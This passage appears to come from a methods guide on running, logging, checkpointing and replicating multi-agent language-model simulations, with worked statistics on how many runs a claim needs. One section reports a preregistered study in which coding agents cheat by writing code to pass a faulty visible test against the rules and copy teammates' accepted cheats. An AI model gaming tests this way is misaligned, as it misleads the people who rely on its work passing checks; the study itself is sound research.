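A checkpoint is a copy of everything the run needs to continue. For the village, this means the store, each agent's memories and conversation history, the queue of coming turns, unfinished tool calls, the simulated time and the state of the random-number generators. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes checkpoints that also include whose turn it is and which message the system is handling. *WhatIf* (2026) presents a program for exploring policies in agent simulations that saves the state after every round. When a user starts a branch from a saved round, the program also copies the interventions people made before that round.

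Some checkpoints hold too little to restart from. The United Nations University's builder saves partial results every five steps, along with each agent's goals and number of memories. That is useful after a crash, but the documentation does not list the memories themselves among the saved data. *RippleCP* (2026) describes coding-agent checkpoints that save files and the transcript but not the state of running programs. A checkpoint of the disk and the agent's context is enough in the software-engineering environment of *SPROUT* (2026), because the harness forbids background programs and so nothing important remains in the computer's memory between turns.

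Researchers can start many branches from one checkpoint, each with fresh randomness, and count how often an event recurs. Suppose the village voted for rationing on day 4. If 46 of 50 branches from that morning also vote for rationing, the vote was already likely by then. If only three do, the original vote was probably a fluke. To find out whether the village would usually have reached that morning in the same condition, the researcher has to branch from earlier checkpoints. If rationing follows in 10% of branches from day 1, 15% from day 2 and 90% from day 3, something on day 2 made the difference, so day 2 is the part of the log to read closely.

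*Repair or Resample* examined 536 failed attempts at web tasks by three multi-agent systems, all running on deepseek-v4-flash at a temperature of zero. SymTrace restored each attempt up to the step where it had gone wrong, then let the model and tools continue live. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of these branches, compared with 68.0% of fresh attempts that started the task over. It recurred in all three branches for 52.4% of the failures, and in all three fresh attempts for 41.4%.

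Most of these failures were therefore not flukes, but even a restart immediately before the mistake often led to a different outcome. Restoring the history helped most when there was more of it. In 71% of cases SymTrace restored only two or three steps. Where it restored at least nine, the same failure recurred about 26 percentage points more often than after a fresh start. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. A manual check of 72 of these judgments found five clear errors, all of them missed recurrences, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

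Live tools made some branches differ for reasons unrelated to the agents. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests. Researchers need to freeze the environment, or at least record such errors, if they want to attribute differences between branches to the model.

Branching can also test causes. To find out whether agent 7's withdrawal led to the vote, a researcher could replace "two meals" with "one" and let the village continue. The later random draws would also differ from those in the original run, so comparing that branch with the original would not isolate the effect of the change. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead compares the changed branches with placebo branches, which repeat the agent's original action and then continue with new random draws. The difference between the two sets estimates the effect of the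 action. Before each intervention, the software re-executes all earlier actions and checks that every tool response matches the record byte for byte.

Alisch and colleagues used checkpoints to separate the effects of personality from those of experience. They saved the complete state of all fifty agents at eleven moments over 65 hours and questioned copies of the agents outside the running world, so the questions could not influence the originals. In one test, they swapped memories between ordinary agents and an agent with an authoritarian personality. Across twenty pairs, the swap moved each agent's answers about 60% of the way towards those of the other agent. Swapping the personality descriptions had almost the same effect. They also restarted a world after swapping two agents' memories and conversations. From its next turn on, each agent behaved like the one whose past it had received.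 All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, so the relative effects of memory and personality might differ with another personality.

Branches also use far fewer tokens than full runs. In the Diplomacy study, the researchers replayed a single phase of the game between 30 and 120 times under different conditions, using about one eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games would have needed. However, replaying a single phase cannot reveal consequences that appear only several phases later.

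### What belongs in a log entry

Each entry should let a reader reconstruct one step without guessing.

| Field | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and cause | A number in the sequence and the entry that triggered this one | Nobody can tell who reacted to whom |
| Times | When the request left, when the response arrived, and the time in the simulated world | Delays look like hesitation |
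| Code version | The identifier of the exact harness code | A patch looks like a change in behaviour |
| Model requested and model returned | The name in the request and the one in the response | A moved alias goes unnoticed |
| Settings | What the researcher chose and what the software sent | Readers believe in a temperature that never applied |
| Rendered prompt | The complete text after the harness filled in memories and observations, with the tool descriptions | A template hides what the agent knew |
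| Raw response | The model's output before parsing, with the reason it stopped | Parser defaults pass for decisions |
| Tool attempts | Every request, result, error and retry | A lost confirmation looks like greed |
| State change | Values before and after | Nobody can check the reported totals |

Here is a shortened record of agent 7's turn. In a real log, the prompt and response would appear in full.

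    {
      "turn": 1207,
      "caused_by": "scheduled turn",
      "agent": 7,
      "game_time": "day 3, 12:00",
      "sent": "2026-12-01T09:14:03Z",
      "received": "2026-12-01T09:14:06Z",
      "code_version": "9f3c2e1",
      "model_requested": "example-model",
      "model_returned": "example-model-2026-09-14",
      "settings_chosen": {"temperature": 0.7},
      "settings_sent": {"temperature": 0.7, "max_tokens": 2000},
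      "prompt": "You live in a village [...] The store holds 71 meals.",
      "response": "I will take two meals. withdraw(2)",
      "stop_reason": "tool request",
      "tool_attempts": [
        {"call": "withdraw(2)", "result": "no reply after 30 s"},
        {"call": "withdraw(2)", "result": "confirmed"}
      ],
      "state_change": {"store_before": 71, "store_after": 67}
    }

The last two fields make the double withdrawal easy to spot. Even this record does not show which settings the provider applied, and the returned model name is only what the provider reports.

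Recording in this detail hardly slows a run. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds per record in memory, which would add about two seconds over 80,000 records.

### Missing reasoning

Many models generate a long reasoning text before they answer. Some providers withhold that text and return only a summary, or nothing. A replay still works because the harness never received the withheld text during the original run. But its absence makes it harder for researchers to explain what an agent did or continue from where it stopped.

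An agent's complete reasoning contains details that a summary drops, although it is not an infallible account of why the agent acted. For example, if an agent asks for two meals and then asks again, its full reasoning might include "the first request probably failed", which would suggest a misunderstanding. A summary might include only the agent's decision to secure food, which would fit hoarding just as well. If a separate model writes the summaries, a change in that model could also make the agents appear to think differently.

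Without access to a model's weights, researchers also can't measure its internal activity. Alisch and colleagues used such activity to score the emotions and traits that their agents expressed as they reasoned. They then used the scores to predict behaviour several hours ahead, such as how many posts an agent would write.

A branch may start without part of the agent's thinking. For example, a Claude Fable 5.2 agent loses its earlier reasoning when an outsider restores it in an unlinked account, and that loss alone could change its next decision.

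Researchers who use such models should at least save everything the provider returns, including blocks they cannot read and the number of hidden tokens. LLMR's *Reproducibility and cost*, a guide to an R package for calling language models, warns that a model can use its entire token allowance on hidden reasoning and return an empty reply. Without the token count, an empty reply in the village's log would look as if the agent had nothing to say.

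### Storage for 15 days

In Emergence World's mixed town, the two Claude agents performed 8,168 actions in 15 days. Ten agents at that pace would perform 40,840. The estimate below assumes one model call per action and four bytes per token.

| Item | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20,000 tokens each | 3.3 GB |
| Responses | 1,000 tokens each | 0.2 GB |
| Tool results, state changes and other fields | 6 KB per action | 0.2 GB |
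| Copies of web pages | 100 a day, 2 MB each | 3 GB |
| Checkpoints | One an hour, 50 MB each | 18 GB |
| Total | | About 25 GB |

Prompt length has the largest effect on the size of the log itself. At 100,000 tokens per prompt, the prompts alone would take 16 GB. But much of each prompt repeats the same instructions and tool descriptions. If 15,000 tokens of a 20,000-token prompt never change, the recorder can store them once and refer to them afterwards, which cuts the prompts from 3.2 GB to 0.8 GB.

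Checkpoints shrink in the same way. The system in *SPROUT* saves only the parts of the disk that changed since the previous checkpoint. If 1 MB changes every hour in the village, the 360 checkpoints take about 0.4 GB instead of 18 GB. With both savings, the whole archive takes less than 5 GB. A researcher who paid for 40,000 model calls can afford to store them all, so the cost of storage is not a good reason to publish a partial log.

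### Existing log formats

No common format records everything needed to replay a long-running agent experiment. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for evaluating models, comes close for shorter tests. It stores a time-ordered transcript of model calls, tool calls and state changes for each attempt at a task, and records the versions of the code and software packages. Researchers running a town of ten agents would have to record it as one very long attempt.

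Many commercial monitoring tools follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, so their logs use the same names for the same things. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that could either prove that nobody had edited a stored record or reconstruct a recorded run without a live model. He develops NovaFabric, which does both, so he had a reason to look for these gaps.

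| Format | Built for | Strength | What a long agent experiment must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Evaluations made up of separate tasks | Detailed transcripts, with code and package versions | Restartable copies of the shared world, operator actions |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Monitoring software in use | Common names across many tools | Full world state, replay, protection against edits |
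| LLMR | Research in R | Full request, reply and returned model version, one record per line | World state, agents' memories |
| ActiveGraph | Agents that react to a shared log | Causes of every event, strict replay, branching | Agents written to follow its rules |
| NovaFabric | Audits | Signed and timestamped records | Replay of tool responses, some kinds of events |

Which fields a log records matters more than its format. A plain text file with one record per line, as LLMR produces, will remain readable long after a particular viewer stops working. LLMR can leave out the messages when they are confidential, but nobody can replay a run from a log that lacks the prompts and responses.

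### Showing that nobody changed the log

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same one. Researchers can link the entries of a log by including each hash in the next:

    hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n-1, contents of entry n)

If someone later changes the store from 67 to 69 meals in turn 1,207, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The researcher could recompute them all to hide the change, so someone else has to hold a copy of the final hash. A public archive or a timestamping service can store it with the date. Anyone who later receives the log can recompute the final hash and compare it with the stored copy.

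Depositing a hash of the log protects it only against edits made after the deposit. A researcher who deposits the hash three months after the run has had three months to edit the entries. Depositing a hash every hour during the run leaves much less time for editing, so a forger would have to invent a consistent history as fast as the agents produce a real one.

A valid hash or signature does not show that a record's contents are true. NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering in its developer's tests, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. A signature can also be valid on an incomplete record. In his ten scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model call but only about 65% of the types of evidence each scenario should have produced.

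Numbered entries help readers notice if someone deletes a record from the middle, but an event the recorder never captured leaves no gap. Readers also wouldn't notice if a researcher ran the village five times and deposited only the most dramatic run. Registering a number for every run before it starts would make that harder to hide. For hosted models, the provider's bill is another check. If the company charged for 50 million tokens and the log accounts for 40 million, some calls are missing.

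## How many runs a claim needs

A complete log can settle what happened in one village, but a claim about how such villages usually fare needs several runs.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the basic version of their rebuilt Emergence World three times under identical rules, for three game days each. One run had 33 crimes, and seven of its ten agents survived. The other two had four crimes in total, but only two agents survived in one and three in the other. A researcher with only one of these runs could have described either a violent society in which most agents survive or a fairly peaceful one in which most die, depending on the run.

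### Ten agents in one world are not ten observations

Agents in the same run share a history. If agent 7's extra meals lead the village to vote for rationing, the vote affects everyone, and ten frugal agents on day 5 are ten consequences of one event. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

    design effect = 1 + (m - 1) × r
    effective number of agents = m / design effect

Here m is the number of agents in each run, and r is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike agents from the same run are than agents from different runs. r is 0 if sharing a run makes no difference and 1 if all the agents in a run always end the same way. With ten agents per run and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten agents provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones.

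| Agents in one run | Effective number if r = 0.05 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 2.0 |

Adding agents to a run soon adds little information. At a correlation of 0.5, a million agents in one world give no more information than two independent ones. Estimating this correlation takes several runs, so researchers with a single run can't tell how many independent agents theirs are equivalent to. For an outcome that belongs to the whole group, such as the day the store runs out, each run gives one observation, however many agents it has.

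The same problem affects actions. In the second study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, one agent committed 827 of the 917 crimes. A test that treated those crimes as independent would mostly measure one agent's behavior repeatedly.

Separate runs are also not always independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions converge, combined three models, four topics and three seeds into 36 cases. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, starting opinions and speaking order, so cases with the same seed shared much of their starting state. The paper therefore does not treat the 36 cases as independent replications, and warns that its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

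### What a handful of runs can show

Suppose the store runs out in every one of n villages. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing this is p multiplied by itself n times. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

    lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the same outcome | Lower bound on its probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
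| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

If the store ends up empty in three out of three villages, it could still last in most villages. Saying that the store "usually" ends up empty requires five out of five. The same calculation works for events that never occurred. If ten runs contain no theft, thefts could still occur in up to 26% of runs.

Comparing two conditions takes more runs. Suppose the store lasts in all three villages that have a notice about rationing and runs out in all three that don't. If the notice made no difference, any three of the six villages would be equally likely to be the ones where the store lasts. There are 20 possible sets of three, and two of them separate the conditions completely (one in each direction), so the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 2/20, or 0.10. With four villages in each condition, there are 70 possible sets, and the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.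 A result below the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore takes at least four runs in each condition, and four are enough only if all the villages in one condition keep their stores and all the villages in the other run out. If the store lasts in nine of ten villages with the notice and five of ten without, the p-value is 0.14. With the same proportions and 20 villages in each condition, it is 0.014.

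For measured quantities, such as a score or a number of crimes, a common approximation is

    runs per condition = 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% level. A difference half as large needs four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which deals with ordinary tests of agents, arrives at about nine runs per agent to detect a gain of two percentage points and 36 to detect a gain of one.

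Results from simulated societies can vary far more between runs than test scores do. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared two ways of proving crimes before punishing them, with five runs of each. Crimes per run ranged from 21 to 68 when proof relied on witnesses, and from 2 to 123 with a record of every action. With that much variation, the formula gives about 35 runs per condition to detect a halving of crime. This is a rough guide, because the formula assumes bell-shaped outcomes and crime counts are often lopsided.

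The team had decided in advance to look for fewer crimes under the complete record in at least three of the five pairs of runs. It found fewer in exactly three, and the totals were almost equal, at 260 and 267. If the two methods worked equally well, chance alone would produce at least three such pairs half the time. The researchers used no significance tests and acknowledge that other runs could have changed a result this close.

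A simple precaution is to run the same condition twice and compare the results. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a group of agents for diagnosing rare diseases, reports a similar comparison. Its developers removed agents that act only after the diagnosis and so could not affect it. The share of correct first guesses still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points across 624 patients, because the diagnosing agent had run again. A reader who didn't know this could have concluded that one of the removed agents had been making the diagnoses less accurate.

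When researchers have enough runs, they can estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which involves drawing many random samples of whole runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average for each sample. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses this method on simulated labour markets with between five and 25 runs per experiment. The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs. Three runs can produce only ten different samples, and none of them contains an outcome that the original runs missed.

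### Choosing which run to show

Papers often describe one run in detail, which is reasonable because readers can't follow the causes of a famine in a table of averages. But publishing only one run can make a rare event look typical if the researcher picks the run because it contains that event. An event with a 10% chance per run has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs. The researcher need not be acting in bad faith, because the most eventful run may seem the best illustration of what the agents can do.

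Calling a run "representative" doesn't solve the problem unless the researcher says by what measure. The three basic runs by Hyland-Wood and colleagues averaged 12 crimes and four survivors, but no run came close to both figures. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long office tasks, similarly notes that a model with variable scores can look strong or weak depending on the run. Emergence World's single reported runs have this weakness because readers don't know how Akkil and colleagues chose them.

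Researchers can limit their own later choices by preregistering the study, which means depositing a dated plan before the first run. The plan should fix the number of runs, the main outcome, how to treat crashed runs and how to choose an example run, such as "the first run" or "the run closest to the median number of survivors". Hyland-Wood and colleagues defined a collapse beforehand as fewer than five of the ten agents alive at the end, and reported all 79 main runs. When one run hit its spending limit five hours early, they first counted crimes in that run and its paired run only up to the hour both had reached. They later repeated the run with a higher limit and reported both versions.

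A preregistered definition can still be a poor one. The same plan called a world "stable" if it did not collapse, passed a vote on the last day and kept crime within a limit. In the first study, worlds with restrictions on crime failed this test only because agents died or no vote passed on the last day. The researchers concluded that the test had measured the economy more than crime. Because they had published the definition, readers could see the problem, and the team couldn't quietly replace it with one that gave a better result.

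### When bullet points change the outcome

Repeating a run under the same conditions shows how much the result varies by chance, but not whether it depends on a choice the researcher never varied. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices in two simulations, with 30 runs per condition and the run as the unit of analysis.

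In one simulation, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent got three points if both cooperated and one if both defected. If only one defected, it got five and the other got nothing. Ye and colleagues instructed the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, study the opponent and adapt. The instructions were formatted as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

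With GPT-5.2, pairs of agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when they read the list instead of the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In October the same group published a more detailed analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which gives the separate comparisons:

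| Model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to list | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | -75.2 points | -1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | -77.7 points | -14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -35.7 points | -36.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | -1.3 points | -7.7 points |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph and 23% with the list. A thousand more runs with the paragraph would have made the 98% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that using a list changes the cooperation rate.

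The three versions don't match word for word. The list and the table both contain the separate instruction "Stay strategic and competitive", while the paragraph mentions competitiveness only in passing. This difference can't explain the gap for GPT-5.2, because the table has the same phrase and produced almost as much cooperation as the paragraph. For Gemini, the list and the table lowered cooperation equally, so the wording might be responsible. The harness may also have affected the results, because it recorded a defection if it couldn't read an answer after one retry. The logs show which answers it could read, so this is easy to check.

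Playing against another agent could increase or hide an agent's sensitivity to format. Switching GPT-5.2 from paragraph to list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programmed opponents, but by 75 points between two agents. Switching from paragraph to table changed it by 59 points against the programs, but by only one point between two agents. A researcher therefore can't test each agent alone and assume that the group will be equally sensitive.

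Other changes to the game had smaller effects. With GPT-5.2, describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised cooperation between two agents by 19 points in the October analysis. Presenting the history of play as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, changed cooperation by at most about six points.

The other simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. For 15 rounds, active agents saw their neighbours' posts and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Ye and colleagues then measured how far agents kept to their own side. Stance assortativity is above zero if agents interact with like-minded agents more than random mixing would produce, and the other measure is the share of interactions within the same side. These are the May results for GPT-5.2:

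| What changed | Stance assortativity | Interactions within the same side |
|---|---|---|
| Links between like-minded agents: few, more, most | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46.2%, 54.2%, 53.8% |
| Best-connected agents: against or for regulation | No significant difference | 69.0% or 75.9% |
| Posts shown to each agent: 5 or 10 | 0.247 or 0.277 | 54.2% or 56.8% |
| Chance of being active each round: 30% or 50% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
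| Rounds remembered: 2 or 4 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first two rows list changes to the simulated society itself, so a different outcome there limits the claim but isn't a flaw in the simulation. On the network with the fewest links between like-minded agents, most interactions were between agents on different sides, and there was no echo chamber.

The October analysis did not reproduce all the results in the last three rows. For GPT-5.2, the effect of showing ten posts instead of five shrank from 0.030 to 0.001, while the effect of activity, absent in May, became clear at 0.068. The October analysis matched runs by seed and used different tests, but a different test can't change the measured difference, so the runs or the set-up must have differed. The May paper did not adjust its p-values for the number of comparisons, which makes a few false positives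 likely. Even 30 runs per condition are not enough to make a small effect reliable when a study tests many effects.

### A checklist of things to vary

Ye and colleagues organise such choices in a taxonomy called TRAILS, which separates changes to the simulated world from changes to how the harness describes that world to the model. The examples here apply the taxonomy to the village.

| Kind of change | What can vary | Example in the village |
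|---|---|---|
| Design: agents | Model and settings | Another model, or a lower temperature |
| | Agent specification | Villagers with different goals |
| | Beliefs and reasoning | A step in which agents reconsider their opinions |
| | Memory | Ten retrieved memories instead of five |
| Design: interaction | Rules of interaction | Fixed or random turn order |
| | Interventions | A rationing notice on day 1 or day 3 |
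| Design: whole system | Environment | One store or two |
| | Population | Ten villagers or fifty |
| Description | Format | Paragraph or bulleted list |
| | Order and placement of instructions | The voting rule before or after the meal rule |
| | Wording | "Take" or "request" a meal |
| | Presentation of history | A transcript or a summary |
| | Sequence | A different opening message |

No study could test all of this. Ye and colleagues advise researchers to start with the choices most closely connected to the claimed cause, to try several alternatives for each, and to use several model families before claiming anything about AI agents in general. They ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests an idea, more when it is meant to explain a cause, and the most when it informs policy. A summary form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, records the choices the researcher tested.

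They also answer three objections. One is that every empirical method is sensitive to its design. They agree, but reply that other fields have routine tests for this, such as rerunning an analysis under every reasonable set of assumptions, and that simulations with language models need their own tests.

Another objection is that AI agents aren't people, so no amount of checking can make their behaviour evidence about human society, and researchers should use simulations only to generate ideas. Ye and colleagues reply that others already use simulations to test policies on public health and online platforms. They argue that a result that survives such checks deserves more weight than one that doesn't, but less than evidence from people. Their reply shows why checks are needed but leaves open how much a simulation can reveal about people. The objection is weaker against studies like Emergence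 World, whose subject is the AI agents themselves.

The third objection is that the checks require too many runs. A baseline plus one alternative for each of the 13 rows in the table makes 14 conditions. With 30 runs each on four models, that is 1,680 runs. Ye and colleagues respond that modest claims need fewer checks, and that a paper that lists what it left untested allows others to fill the gaps. This approach works for short games. For a 15-day town simulation, testing even one alternative wording with 30 runs would be a large project.

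### Seventeen short experiments

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, kept runs short in order to do more of them. The study used 17 preregistered experiments to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had up to 20 tool calls to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that a correct program failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

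When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, even though the record was still empty. Researchers running a long simulation would probably have stopped there and attributed the difference to teamwork. Vaid ran another experiment and traced it to one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents who read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 sessions, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

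Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid placed the same cheat in the record and changed one detail at a time. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats also cheated.

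Each agent is a sound unit of evidence in these experiments because it saw a prepared record and then worked in its own copy of the task, so no agent could influence another. Most conditions had 84 agents, with six attempts at each of 14 problems, and Vaid compared the conditions within each problem. Before each experiment, the plan fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the analysis code and a predicted range for each hypothesis, so nobody could adjust the prediction afterwards to fit the result.

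Vaid's total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in every round, and the figures for two of the experiments with several rounds imply at most about 12,400 different agents. About 80% of the total ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid plans to release the protocols, results and code with the published article, so outsiders can't check the preregistration until then.

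The largest experiment also has the problem of shared histories. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let the others see their neighbours' code for five rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In randomly linked networks 34% of agents cheated, compared with 26% in tightly clustered ones, but Vaid warns that the design had little power to detect this difference. The comparison includes thousands of agents but only a handful of networks. About a third of the observations came from a second programming problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The choice of problem mattered more than the shape of the network, but the experiment included only two problems.

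### Slow changes and short runs

Short experiments are good at measuring a single step, such as how an agent reacts when it sees an accepted cheat. To predict a long run from them, a researcher has to assume that the step stays the same from day to day. Even if it does, a small error in the measured daily rate becomes a large error in the prediction. Suppose short runs show that the village gets through a day without a fight 95% of the time. At that rate, the village has a 46% chance of 15 peaceful days in a row. If the true daily rate is 97%, the chance is 63%, and if it is 93%, the chance is 34%.

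Long runs may well change how agents behave, because memories accumulate. Vaid tested part of this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Whether a bad habit lasts for weeks may therefore depend on what the harness carries from one turn to the next, and a short experiment with a different memory system could give the wrong answer.

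A short run can also end before the effect under study has time to appear. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their third study for two game days and looked at whether punished agents committed further crimes. In eight cases the agent did not, but seven of those punishments came in the last two hours of a run, leaving little time to reoffend. The team had also made the town's clock-based rules five times faster to fit the shorter runs. Agents therefore got hungry sooner but didn't think or talk any faster, so they had fewer turns in which to respond to hunger.

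For events that are equally likely on any day, many short runs work as well as fewer long ones with the same total number of days. If each village has a 1% chance of a fight per day, 150 villages observed for one day and ten villages observed for 15 days both have a 78% chance of containing at least one fight. But if fights break out only after ten days of growing resentment, the 150 one-day villages will never have any.

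Researchers can sometimes repeat a long experiment many times. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each covering 30 simulated days, which the researchers compared with 30 separate months of activity on Voat, a real forum similar to Reddit. Simulated days can require little computation if the agents do little in each one. The number of decisions that build on one another therefore measures a run's length better than the number of simulated days.

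### What repetition costs

Few papers publish the cost of a long run, but the earlier storage estimate allows a rough calculation. Ten agents that make 40,840 calls in 15 days, with 20,000 tokens in each prompt and 1,000 in each response, use about 817 million input tokens and 41 million output tokens. At list prices, a run would cost about $184 with Grok 4.1 Fast or $1,120 with its replacement, Grok 4.3. Ten runs would cost about $1,800 or $11,200. Discounts for repeated text could reduce these costs considerably.

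Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a much smaller world, with ten agents taking one turn per game hour. The run that hit its spending limit had used $10 of model calls in 43 game hours. At that rate, 15 game days would cost about $84. The ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues used about 22,400 processor-hours, which would cost about $45,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

Researchers with a fixed budget, say 150 village-days, have to choose between more runs, longer runs and branches from a saved checkpoint.

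| Way to spend 150 village-days | What the team can learn | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of 15 days | How often an outcome occurs by the end | An event with a 10% chance is absent from all ten runs about a third of the time |
| Thirty runs of 5 days | Early differences, with narrower uncertainty | Everything after day 5 |
| One run of 15 days and 45 three-day branches from day 12 | How far events up to day 12 had already decided the ending | Whether other villages reach a similar day 12 |
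| Five runs of 15 days, each with five three-day branches | Both of these, less precisely | Small differences between conditions |

The 45 branches share the first 12 days, so they count as only one history for a claim about villages in general, even though they are the largest sample by number. They are 45 separate observations if the claim is about that village from day 12 onwards. A five-day run may also cost less than a third as much as a 15-day run, because prompts tend to grow as agents collect memories.

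A sensible plan is to do two or three full pilot runs to see when the villages begin to differ and by how much, put those figures into the formula for the number of runs, and fix that number before the main study. A team that instead adds runs one pair at a time, tests after each pair and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will report a difference more than 5% of the time when none exists.

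## What happened when others repeated or re-analysed agent experiments

At least three groups have repeated experiments with GovSim, a simulated community of AI agents that share a limited resource, and all three confirmed part of the original results. Researchers who tried to repeat studies of commercial models in software engineering had much less success. Two other teams agree that groups of models come to share a name for something, but disagree about why.

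### The fishery game

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether groups of AI agents can share a resource without using it up. In the fishery version of the game, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty before their first discussion. The game ends after 12 months, or earlier if fewer than five tons remain.

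Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times in each of three scenarios, the fishery and two others with the same mathematics (a shared pasture and a polluted river). The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. They concluded that only the largest models can sustain a shared resource. They also found that groups last longer with a prompt based on "universalization", which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

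These games are far smaller than a multi-day simulation. The original estimate for a full fishery run is about 680,000 input tokens, roughly 1/1,200 of the earlier estimate for a 15-day town simulation.

### Repeating the fishery

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models. The code was public, but it relied on outdated software and its setup files did not work. The original team fixed the files after Curvo and colleagues contacted them. The commercial models had not yet been retired and were still available under the same dated names.

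Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time and paid the model fees themselves, so they ran each set-up three times instead of five and left out the Claude models and three large open-weight ones.

Without the universalization prompt, the same models passed and failed as in the original. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted 12 months in every run, and the other six models collapsed within two months. Three survivals in three runs only show that the probability of survival is at least 37%. Including the original five runs, GPT-4-turbo survived all eight, which raises its lower bound to 69%.

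However, these were the easiest results to repeat, because all eight models had either always survived or never survived in the original fishery. Three other models had mixed results there: GPT-4 survived in one run of five, Qwen-110B in two and Claude 3 Opus in three. Repeats were most likely to come out differently for these three models, but Curvo and colleagues ran none of them. The original team estimated that a full game cost $20 with Claude 3 Opus and $30 with GPT-4, so three runs of each would have cost about $150.

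The reproduction also left out the pasture and the river, where the large models did much worse. GPT-4-turbo never failed in the fishery, but it sustained the resource in only one of its ten original runs across the pasture and river. The reproduction therefore supports the claim that GPT-4-turbo can manage the fishery, but not the broader claim that it can manage shared resources.

### Comparing the finer figures

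Curvo and colleagues write that their results agree with the original within its margin of error. The averages for the fishery without the extra prompt show where that holds:

| Model | Months survived: original | Months survived: repeat | Tons caught per agent: original | Tons caught per agent: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 108.8 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
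| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 27.3 |

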